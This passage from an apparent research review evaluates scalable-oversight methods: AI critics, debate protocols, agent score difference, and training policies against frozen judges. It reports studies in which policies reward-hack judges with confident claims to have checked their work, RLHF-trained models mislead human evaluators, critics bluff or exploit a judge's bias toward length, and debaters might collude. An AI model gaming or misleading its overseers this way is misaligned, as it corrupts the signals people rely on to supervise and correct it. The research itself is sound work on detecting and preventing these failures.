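Later studies found smaller gains on more varied tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, combined human verdicts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and reached 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. Their study was far too small to establish whether the 0.4-point difference was real. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence did not indicate whether it was right. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human or assisted verdicts. Even with the best-performing selection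 rule for each, the results averaged 0.3 points worse than the better of the two sources.

### When the critic is confident and wrong

Over-reliance means trusting help that is wrong. It is easy to miss in average accuracy, because people who copy the model become more accurate wherever the model is right. Testers can expose it by reporting people's accuracy separately for items the model got right and items it got wrong. The last two columns of this table give the percentage-point change in people's accuracy when they had help.

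| Study and form of help | Person alone | Model alone | Person with help | Change where model was right | Change where model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues: evidence only, low-confidence items | 69.3% | 60.5% | 73.3% | +8.0 | +2.5 |
| Xu and colleagues: top two answers, low-confidence items | 28.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% | +17.4 | +5.3 |
| Shi and colleagues: top three answers | 62.5% | 65.3% | 61.7% | +7.3 | −16.1 |
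| Shi and colleagues: task split into parts | 62.5% | about 63.4% | 64.5% | +11.5 | −14.4 |

The two gains where the model was wrong, +2.5 and +5.3, were not statistically significant. In the Xu experiment, people with help outscored the model by less than one item out of 122, and most of their improvement came from adopting its correct answers.

When Shi and colleagues split tasks into parts, people with help scored slightly higher than both unaided people and the model. But on items the model got wrong, help lowered people's accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8%. So a method can pass the three-way comparison and still make people worse at catching the model's errors. Accuracy also fell on detailed plans for unsafe actions by AI agents, from 89.7% for unaided groups to 81.2% after they saw three candidate answers.

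Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so the help may not have caused the whole drop. On two of the datasets, the benchmark model could search the web but the assistant couldn't, so people didn't always see the answer that the researchers counted as the model's.

The most promising remedy for over-reliance is to show people evidence without a conclusion. Jain and colleagues tested nine displays of their AI fact-checker's work, all with warnings that the material might mislead. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did very well when the AI was right, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Search results with selected quotations helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments also avoided over-reliance, but didn't help even when the AI was right.

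The benefit of evidence may not last. Combining the AI's confident verdicts with votes by evidence-assisted raters gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for unassisted raters in an earlier round, but the pool of raters had gained experience between the two rounds. In a later round, after more practice, the combined score with unassisted raters was 90.3%, and evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help.

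Hiding which answer a model prefers doesn't seem to be enough to help people catch its mistakes. Shi and colleagues showed candidate answers in random order, without confidence scores. When the model's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about lying, and 16% of the time on a set about emotional conversations.

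Splitting a task into parts keeps people from seeing a ready-made verdict, and Xu and colleagues found no sign of over-reliance when they did this. But splitting did not help detect deception. For example, when the task was to judge a suspicious conversation about gardening, the model's questions to people were about the gardening advice and never about whether the AI was behaving deceptively. Splitting also doesn't keep people's judgments independent if the model fills in most of the parts. On one of Shi and colleagues' datasets, the model filled in 96% of them, so people mainly reviewed its answers.

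Another option is to have people commit to a verdict before they see the critique. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance, but none of these three studies tried it.

People can also rely too much on a critic when it finds nothing. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee. Testers could measure this by telling reviewers that the critic found no problems in a set of faulty programs, then checking whether these reviewers catch fewer faults than reviewers who had no critic.

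## Testing whether debate improves a judge's verdicts

An AI critic can miss a fault or invent one, and in assisted feedback nobody responds to the critic. In a debate, the model that gave the answer can reply, and the judge hears both sides. Debate improves the judge's verdicts if, on the same set of answers, the judge is right more often after a debate than under some stated alternative.

The answers have to stay the same across formats because a change in the answers could be mistaken for a change in the judging. If a model wrote more careful code when it expected a critic, the judge would face fewer subtle bugs in the debates and score higher without judging any better. Elasky and colleagues avoided this by generating each answer once and reusing it in every format, except in one consultancy run with Gemini models.

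### What debate has to beat

Researchers have compared debate with at least five alternatives, and a gain means something different in each case.

| Comparison | What the judge has to go on | What a gain for debate shows |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The question, and the proposed answer if there is one | Debate is better than no help |
| Judge's prior belief | What the same judge thought before the debate | The debate corrected more verdicts than it spoiled |
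| Assigned consultancy | One model arguing for an answer the testers chose, often the wrong one | Hearing both sides beats hearing one side picked at random |
| Open consultancy | One model arguing for the answer it prefers | An opponent adds something to the model's own judgement |
| Two consultants | Two models, each defending its own answer | The gain comes from opposition and not just from extra computing |

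Comparing debate with assigned consultancy makes debate look better, because the consultant is forced to defend wrong answers it would not have chosen. Suppose a consultant would pick the right answer to 80 of 100 two-option questions, and a judge accepts 90% of its claims when they are right and 70% when they are wrong. If testers assign the consultant the wrong side half the time, the judge gets 60 questions right. If the consultant picks its own side, as in open consultancy, the judge gets 78 right. A judge who gets 75 right after a debate therefore scores 15 points higher than with assigned consultancy, but 3 points lower than with open consultancy.

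Open consultancy has a different weakness, which is that its results depend on the model's honesty. If the model in this example deliberately chose the wrong side every time, the same judge would get only 30 questions right. Open consultancy is the fairer comparison for deciding how to use today's models, but it gives little indication of how well the judge would do with a model that tried to mislead.

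A debate also uses more computing than a single consultant, which could explain a gain. Elasky and colleagues checked this by having two consultants work independently on programming problems, each defending its own solution. Adding the second consultant made no significant difference with the larger of two judges and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points with the smaller one. Extra one-sided argument was no substitute for a critic with either judge, though the researchers call these results preliminary and didn't repeat the check on puzzles.

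### Agent score difference

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong way to compare supervision methods. In the paper's hypothetical method, OpenTrust, a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models usually pick the right answer to questions that are easy for them, so this judge would be very accurate. In a quick check on school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. But OpenTrust involves no supervision, and would fail as soon as the model had a reason to lie.

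Their alternative is the agent score difference, which measures how much better a model does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood:

$$\text{agent score difference} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after a model has argued for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after a model has argued for that one. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they don't have to add up to one. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. A difference of zero means that a model does as well by arguing for the false answer as for the true one, and a negative difference means that it does better by arguing for the false one.

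The agent score difference adds information about incentives that accuracy leaves out, but it can't replace accuracy. Suppose two judges each listen to a consultant. The trusting judge gives a probability of 0.9 to whatever the consultant argues for, while the wary judge gives 0.45 to true claims and 0.15 to false ones. If the consultant is honest 95% of the time, the trusting judge is right 95% of the time, and the wary judge, who rejects everything, is right 5% of the time. The agent score difference is zero for the trusting judge and about 1.1 for the wary one. A model trained to persuade the wary judge would therefore have an incentive to be truthful, but nobody would want to act on that judge's verdicts.

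In a debate where two identical models speak at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever of them is telling the truth. The two probabilities therefore add up to one, and the agent score difference carries the same information as the judge's confidence in the right answer. For a judge who hears no arguments, the score difference depends only on what the judge already believed. Researchers can therefore compare debate, consultancy and the unaided judge on one scale without deciding how often a consultant would lie.

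Sudhir and colleagues compared debate with other oversight methods on 100 school mathematics questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Debate had the highest agent score difference, meaning it gave honest models the largest advantage over deceptive ones. Consultancy, in which the judge could question the model, did worse than giving the judge no help, and the researchers suspect that conversation made this judge easier to manipulate. The experiment was a small demonstration with one judge. Its deceptive models were also told to argue for false answers, and they may be less convincing than models that have learned to deceive.

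### Results from 2022 to 2024

Early experiments with human judges were discouraging. In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues published *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, and then found that adding a second turn didn't help either. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had debaters argue about a text that the judge couldn't read, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues got a similar result in 2024 with language models as debaters, and found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

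*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, code and logic, where the judge models could see everything the debaters saw. Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, and debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer directly.

This pattern fits the idea that debate had mainly helped judges find evidence, but the studies also differed in their judges, debaters and rules.

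### When a critic helps a judge who can see everything

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles, with nothing hidden from the judge. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed. Both then made two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model from the same family decided whether the solution was correct. They compared debate with open consultancy, so neither format made a model defend an answer it rejected.

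Debate raised the judge's macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in three of the five debater-judge pairings. One of these gains fell to 7 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. In the other two pairings, debate had no detectable effect, although the tests could have missed gains smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

A later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added three pairings on competition mathematics. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 for all eight pairings. Model names include the size in billions of parameters where it is public.

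| Task | Debater and judge | Answer only | Open consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
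| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In the three successful pairings on puzzles and code, debate mainly helped judges reject wrong solutions. False acceptances fell from 18.3% of all verdicts to 8.3% with the Gemini models, from 27.7% to 18.5% with the Claude models, and from 16.0% to 8.7% with the larger Qwen pair. False alarms changed by less than 3 percentage points in each pairing.

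A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 might favour debate, because a judge who guesses at random scores higher when its verdicts are evenly split, and consultancy pushes judges towards agreement. In reply, Elasky and colleagues reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. A judge who knows nothing scores 50% however often it agrees. Debate's gains on this measure were 13 to 14 points in the same three pairings, so they aren't a product of the scoring rule.

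The mathematics results depend heavily on what debate is compared with. With the gpt-oss models, debate beat consultancy by 6 points but did no better than showing the judge the bare answer. Consultancy had made the judge worse, and debate only returned it to the level it reached with the bare answer. With the larger Qwen pair, debate beat consultancy by 15 points but the bare answer by only 5. These three rows are also less reliable than the others, because the answer keys for the mathematics problems contain only final answers.

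Changing the judge had a similar effect. The original instructions told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example themselves. The researchers tried removing these instructions, replacing the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that was debating, and then doing both.

| Judge on the programming problems | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
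|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original instructions | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler instructions | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original instructions | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler instructions | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points |

Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14 points to 1.9, which isn't statistically significant. Debate scores barely moved, so nearly all of the decline came from better judging under consultancy. About half of the original advantage disappeared when the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions. But simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format, partly because it more often failed to give its verdict in the required form. Testers who want to know what an opponent adds should therefore find the best instructions for each format before comparing the formats.

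### Whether the judge checks the critic

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

Debate can fail even when the debater is better at checking solutions than at producing them. The debater was better at checking in all five original pairings, but debate failed in two of them. In those two, the critic was no better at checking than the judge was alone, so it had nothing useful to add.

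In one programming problem, the judge used a critic's claim to find a bug. The program had to build a tree (a branching network) whose branches have a given total size, or report that no such tree exists. The proposed program accepted totals that were too small for any tree. When the judge saw only the program, it reran the examples from the problem statement and approved it. After the critic stated the true minimum, the judge tried a three-node tree, saw that the program returned one with the wrong total, and rejected the program.

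In one failed debate, the critic pointed out that a program gave the wrong result for an input of zero. The gpt-oss judge drew up a table of test cases, wrongly claimed that the program handled zero separately, and approved it with 99% confidence.

To see how common each behaviour was, the researchers had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' written reasoning. It found that in the three successful pairings, judges did some checking of their own in 91% to 100% of their correct verdicts after a debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after debate. For the smallest Qwen judge, the figure fell from 67% to 53%. No person checked Claude Opus's labels, so the large contrasts are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

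This explanation is in some tension with the later post, in which Elasky and colleagues say that judges are probably "just rubber stamping" the critic. The scores are consistent with rubber stamping, since the judge's macro-F1 after hearing the critic was within 3 points of the critic's own in the successful pairings. Using the critic's verdict directly would have worked about as well. A judge can also write out a convincing check after it has already sided with the critic.

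The larger Qwen judge did much worse on problems the critic got wrong, although those problems may have been harder. A cleaner test would give judges both sound and deliberately false critiques of the same solutions. Judges who check the critiques should reject the false ones.

For anyone thinking of using debate to label outputs, Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit beforehand. It would work as follows:

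1. Take a small sample of the intended tasks with known answers.
2. Measure how well the critic and the unaided judge each tell right answers from wrong ones.
3. Read some of the judge's verdicts to see whether it checks the critic's claims.
4. Use debate only where the critic is ahead and the judge does check.

The audit is sensible and takes little work, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers derived both conditions from the same five pairings, and they call the critic's advantage a well-supported hypothesis, not an established law. In each pairing, either both conditions held or both failed, so the experiment can't show whether one matters more. Both may also be signs of a more capable judge. To test the audit properly, someone would have to use it to predict the results of new pairings before running the debates. An audit on a small sample may also be inconclusive, because a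 critic's five-point lead on 100 answers could easily be luck.

### What rebuttals add

Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and that statement matched 94% to 99% of the verdicts reached by judges who saw the full debate. Dropping the rest of the debate cut the estimated cost of the Claude debates from $1.55 to $0.76 a puzzle.

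This seems to conflict with the theory behind debate, in which a long exchange narrows a large dispute to one small point the judge can check. The problems may have been too simple for that process to matter. Sudhir and colleagues also found no significant effect of extra turns and suggest the same explanation. Speeches might still be useful when models train on debates, but these experiments didn't test that.

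It is also unclear whether the experiments tested debate at all. The commenter who questioned macro-F1 said that a critic who is free to agree sounds more like an elaborate grader than an adversary, and Elasky and colleagues accept that their format isn't adversarial. Their results are good evidence for getting one independent critique from a capable model, but weaker evidence about a contest in which one side has to defend a falsehood and is trying to win.

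### Human judges with prior beliefs

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of debate on people. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Participants chose the statement they thought was true before and after reading the debate. The researchers also asked what participants believed about the general subject, and kept the groups roughly balanced between people who were right about it and people who were wrong.

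The study analysed 507 human judgements across five experiments, but the main result comes from 92 people who each read one debate. Their accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people each questioned a single consultant, whom the researchers had assigned to argue for either the true or the false statement. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

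The debate group started below 50%, so part of its gain could have come from random guessing. If all 92 people had answered by tossing a coin, about 50% would have been right, a gain of almost 9 points with no help from the debate. But people tossing coins would be as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one, so the changes of mind are more informative than the overall scores.

| | Debate | Assigned consultancy |
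|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 of 92 (41%) | 41 of 80 (51%) |
| Wrong before, right after | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right before, wrong after | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Right after | 53 of 92 (58%) | 39 of 80 (49%) |

People who read a debate were over three times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one, so drift towards chance can't easily explain the whole gain. Consultants corrected a slightly larger share of wrong answers than debates did, but they also talked many more people out of right ones. This is to be expected when half the consultants argue for the false statement and listeners can't tell which ones do.

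The unequal starting points also affect the comparison between the groups. If the consultancy group had started at 41.3% and people had changed their minds at the same rates, it would have finished at about 47%, an apparent gain of 6 points, even though consultancy gave people no ability to tell true from false. If both groups had started at 50%, the same rates of switching would have taken the debate group to about 62% and the consultancy group to 49%. Debate still has an advantage after this adjustment, but its gain shrinks from 16 points to about 12. With so few people, the evidence for a difference between the adjusted results is only borderline.

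Two other groups read the same kind of debate and answered again before going on to group discussions. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among 127 people in one group, and from 50.5% to 54.3% among 105 in the other. Across all three groups, which had 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5%, close to chance, to 58.6%. This 10-point gain is probably a better estimate of the debates' effect than the 16-point headline gain, which was the largest of the three.

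Accuracy was still modest for a supervisor. Among people who began with the wrong general belief, it rose from 20% to 44% in the main debate group, so most of them still chose the false statement. Carro and colleagues raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% by sorting readers of the same debate into groups of three and weighting each vote by confidence. Letting people discuss the debate made them more confident but no more accurate.

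The study's comparison also favored debate because it used assigned consultancy. An open consultant would probably have argued for the true statement most of the time, because the facts were likely to be in its training data, and debate might not have beaten open consultancy. Testing open consultancy would show whether people need an opponent on such questions or only a model that is trying to tell the truth.

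### Model judges on the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to model judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that wasn't quite significant, and it did about as badly with a consultant. Three other commercial models showed no significant change. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

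These figures don't show that people are better at judging debates. Most of the commercial models could already answer the questions correctly before the debate, so they had little room to improve, while people started near 50% accuracy. After the debate, the commercial models were still far more accurate than the human judges.

To leave more room for improvement, the researchers told some models to take on a false belief about the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the true statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 4% to 20%. But the researchers also told the models to revise the belief if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so a model that kept it may just have been playing the assigned role. A fairer comparison would use facts too recent for the judge models to have learned, so that people and models both start without knowing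 the answer.

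## Testing supervision while a model is trained against it

The experiments on critiques and debate scored judges on fixed outputs. Those scores give little idea of how easily a policy will find the judge's mistakes once training rewards it for doing so.

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 answers, 600 of them right. It accepts 540 of the right answers and only 20 of the wrong ones, so 92% of its verdicts are correct. But the 20 wrong answers it accepted all end with a confident claim to have checked the result, and the judge would accept any wrong answer that included this claim. A policy can learn to add the claim much faster than it can learn to solve harder problems. Once the claim is on all 400 wrong answers, the judge accepts 940 answers instead of 560. The policy still gets 600 right and the judge itself is unchanged, but only 54% of the verdicts are now correct, and the judge's MCC has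 dropped from 0.84 to −0.21.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that judges that performed similarly on fixed answers had very different effects in training. They fine-tuned small judge models to reproduce the quality scores given by a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Some judges reasoned before scoring and others scored directly. After fine-tuning, the two kinds differed much less in how well they agreed with the larger model. But policies trained with the direct-scoring judges received more and more reward from those judges while their scores from the larger model began to fall. Policies trained with the reasoning judges got very high scores from the larger model, though these later turned out to be undeserved.

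### Signs that a policy is exploiting its judge

Testers can detect reward hacking by using held-out questions to track the policy's reward, its accuracy against the answer key, and the judge's MCC throughout training.

| Reward | Accuracy | Judge's MCC | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Steady | The policy is learning the task |
| Rises | Falls | Falls | The policy is exploiting the judge |
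| Falls | Rises or falls | Falls | A critic is persuading the judge to reject right answers |

The clearest sign that a policy is exploiting its judge is that reward rises while accuracy and MCC fall. Rising reward alone isn't enough evidence, because reward also rises when the policy is learning.

MCC can fall slightly even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has an MCC of 0.70 when 65% of the answers are right, but 0.68 when 75% are. The mistakes that remain after a policy improves may also be subtler, and so harder for any judge to catch. Testers can reduce this second problem by looking only at questions the policy gets wrong both before and after training, and comparing how often the judge accepts the wrong answers each time.

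### When people are the judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge model outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. One 7-billion-parameter model was trained to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five people judged the answers, with three minutes per question and access to the passage. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program, and could run their own tests.

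The training reward came from automatic scoring rather than from these people. For the passages, a reward model, trained to imitate human ratings, gave the score. Wen and colleagues tried one trained on judgements of the same task and another trained on general chat preferences. For the programs, they rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

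| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False acceptances, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but people approved their outputs more often. With the task-specific reward, people chose the wrong one of two answers more than half the time.

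Carelessness doesn't explain the change, since people spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers, and these models misled people far less often when their answers were wrong. This suggests that the flaws in the reward caused the change, rather than reinforcement learning as such.

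The models were small by current standards, and the programming reward was crude. The judges also had no AI help, so the study shows the failure that scalable oversight is supposed to prevent but doesn't test any way to prevent it.

Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It worked well on a model that other researchers had built to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on models that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training. A detector's success on planted deception may therefore be poor evidence that it can catch deception that arises unintentionally.

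### Adding a critic to the training

The most direct test of whether debate prevents reward hacking is an experiment by Kenton and colleagues, who trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition mathematics. They used a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge and kept it frozen throughout. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The policy began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

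Kenton and colleagues compared three ways of rewarding the policy. In the baseline, the judge read a solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. In the debate version, a critic first wrote an objection to the solution. The third version, which served as a ceiling, used an automatic checker to compare the final answer with the answer key. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The share of votes for the solution became the reward for the proposer, which had written it, and the critic received the rest. A single model learned both roles, and neither the judge nor the other player could see its reasoning.

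After training, the developers would keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the critic. Kenton and colleagues therefore accept that the critic may lie, as long as the pressure makes the proposer's solutions correct. They care most about the policy's accuracy and use MCC to help explain it.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | Accuracy after the peak | Judge's MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% | Falls | Falls steadily |
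| Judge with critic | 74.74% | Holds | Stable for much longer |
| Answer key | 77.30% | Levels off | No judge |

Debate gained 2.11 of a possible 4.67 percentage points, the 45% of the gap mentioned earlier. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than this small gain, and they are probably right, because someone training on a task without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks. In the baseline, they would see reward still rising and keep training while the policy got worse.

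Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The evidence is also weaker because the comparison pools three baseline runs and four debate runs, and the debate runs used different word limits or instructions.

Slower training may also account for some of the stability. The researchers cut the learning rate for debate to a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. If the baseline had learned that slowly, it might have taken longer to start exploiting the judge. A delay can't easily explain all of the stability, since debate's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then held. But a baseline with the same learning rate and the same number of proposer updates would be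 a fairer comparison.

Other changes to the judge's task didn't help. When the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, the policy learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline. Making the policy write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper.

Kenton and colleagues also trained on a random fifth of the problems. The answer-key version then did much worse on new problems, but the baseline's ability to win reward carried over well. They suggest that a policy may be able to exploit the same weakness in a judge on every question, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. This undermines a standard check for overfitting, in which developers compare results on training questions and new ones, because a policy that has learned a general way of fooling the judge will earn high reward on both.

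### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words. The judge's MCC fell most with no critic, less with a critic, and least when the proposer could also reply to the critic. Accuracy followed the same order. When the proposer could reply, training with the weakened judge produced a policy nearly as accurate as training with the ordinary judge and only a critic.

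The reply made no difference with the ordinary judge, which fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals added nothing on fixed answers. Replies did improve the results with the weakened judge, so extra rounds may be worthwhile only when a judge can't work out the answer alone. The players in those debates weren't especially honest, though, and didn't argue the way proponents of debate hope they will. Critics often bluffed, and proposers responded with accusations and emphatic language.

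In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but training raised its peak to about the usual level, both with and without a critic. The proposer learned to ignore the instruction because correct answers earned more reward. As before, debate reached a higher peak and kept the judge more reliable. With the weakened judge, they also told the critic to mislead. The judge did worse, but the proposer still reached roughly the same peak accuracy.

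Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild stress test. Training can easily override an instruction in a prompt, and the policy had no goal of its own that would lead it to resist training. A model that had learned to deceive might give correct answers during training but keep its tendency to deceive, and this experiment couldn't detect that. Debate also depends on each model trying to win, but two such models could cooperate to fool the judge.

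### When the critic exploits the judge

The benefits depended on limiting the critic's objections to 50–150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. The judge was biased towards long arguments, and adding the critic meant that two players could exploit this bias instead of one.

Even with the 150-word limit, critics learned to quibble over the wording of problems. They did this whether their instructions were to be honest or to attack, because they earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. The limit may also leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle flaw. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

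They contrast their results with those of another group that trained debaters at about the same time, also on mathematics and with a weaker judge model. In that experiment, the proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the other group's easier dataset. That group's policy could already solve most of the problems, and its judge was accurate from the start. They think this is why the other group had to limit the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. A critic trained in this setting has little left to learn about finding real errors, so persuasion may be the easiest way for it to gain reward. Kenton and colleagues also used more capable models and updated all of the policy's weights.

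But easy problems can't be the whole explanation, because the critics in the unrestricted runs exploited the judge on harder problems. The word limit looks like the more important difference. To test this, someone would have to run both limits on both datasets with the same models.

A proposer can become more accurate while the judge's verdicts get worse, because reward depends on how differently the judge treats right and wrong answers. Consider two judges when 80% of the answers are right:

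| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts correct | Advantage of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh, swayed by the critic | 30% | 5% | 43% | 25 points |
| Lenient | 98% | 90% | 80% | 8 points |

Like the wary judge in the earlier example, the harsh judge is wrong more than half the time, but it gives the policy a stronger incentive to answer correctly. The incentive disappears only when the critic can get the judge to reject right and wrong answers equally often, which may have happened when the critic had no word limit. Testers who want to know whether hacking will damage the policy should therefore report acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately.

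### A cheaper substitute for training

A full training run is expensive, so it would help to rule out bad debate rules beforehand. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment tried to do this without changing a model's weights. In best-of-N selection, a model writes several answers and the judge picks its favourite. Choosing from more answers puts more pressure on the judge, roughly as further training would.

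The group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker judge scored every combination. From these scores, the researchers could calculate what would happen if the proposer or the critic chose the best of any number $n$ of its attempts. If the pool has $N$ solutions and the judge's favourite has rank $N$, the chance of selecting the solution with rank $r$ is:

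$$P(r) = \left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The first term is the chance that none of the $n$ draws ranks above $r$, and the second is the chance that all of them rank below it. In a pool of 50, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected with one draw and an 18% chance with ten. Researchers can use the formula to vary the pressure on each player separately without generating anything new, although each question cost about $500 in model calls.

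Selecting solutions to programming problems by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, the same warning sign as in training. Adding a critic countered this on programming problems and formal proofs. Allowing a reply helped further on programming and abstract puzzles but hurt on the proofs. Giving the proposer extra thinking tokens instead of a debate worked less well than debate on programming and puzzles but better on the proofs.

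Selecting stronger critiques made no measurable difference to the proposer's accuracy. An ordinary prompted critic was about as good as one optimised to win. This conflicts with Kenton and colleagues, who found that frozen critics did no better than no critic and concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer.

The two methods may disagree because selection can only choose among outputs that the model already produces fairly often. In reinforcement learning, a policy can gradually develop a trick that it almost never used at the start, and a frozen critic may not catch it. Selection also works on each question separately, so it can't discover a trick and spread it to all of them. In the Kenton experiment, tricks that work across questions seemed to spread most easily. The frozen critics in the two studies may also have differed in quality.

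Arcadia's null result is weak evidence. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, and the estimates became noisier as the group selected harder among critiques. The debaters had no hidden reasoning, so a critic sometimes raised several false objections before it found a real flaw, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it. The group treats this narrow method as a filter, claiming that a protocol must show benefits under best-of-N selection to work in training. That claim seems too strong, because the filter would reject a working protocol if trained critics matter only after the proposer has learned new ways to mislead. Best-of-N selection is more useful for finding judges that fail early than for deciding that a critic doesn't need training.

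### When the reference judge is fooled too

All of these tests used tasks with answer keys. For tasks without them, such as judging the quality of an essay, Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring progress with a more powerful judge model that plays no part in training. But a policy trained to fool the weaker judge may also learn to fool the stronger one.

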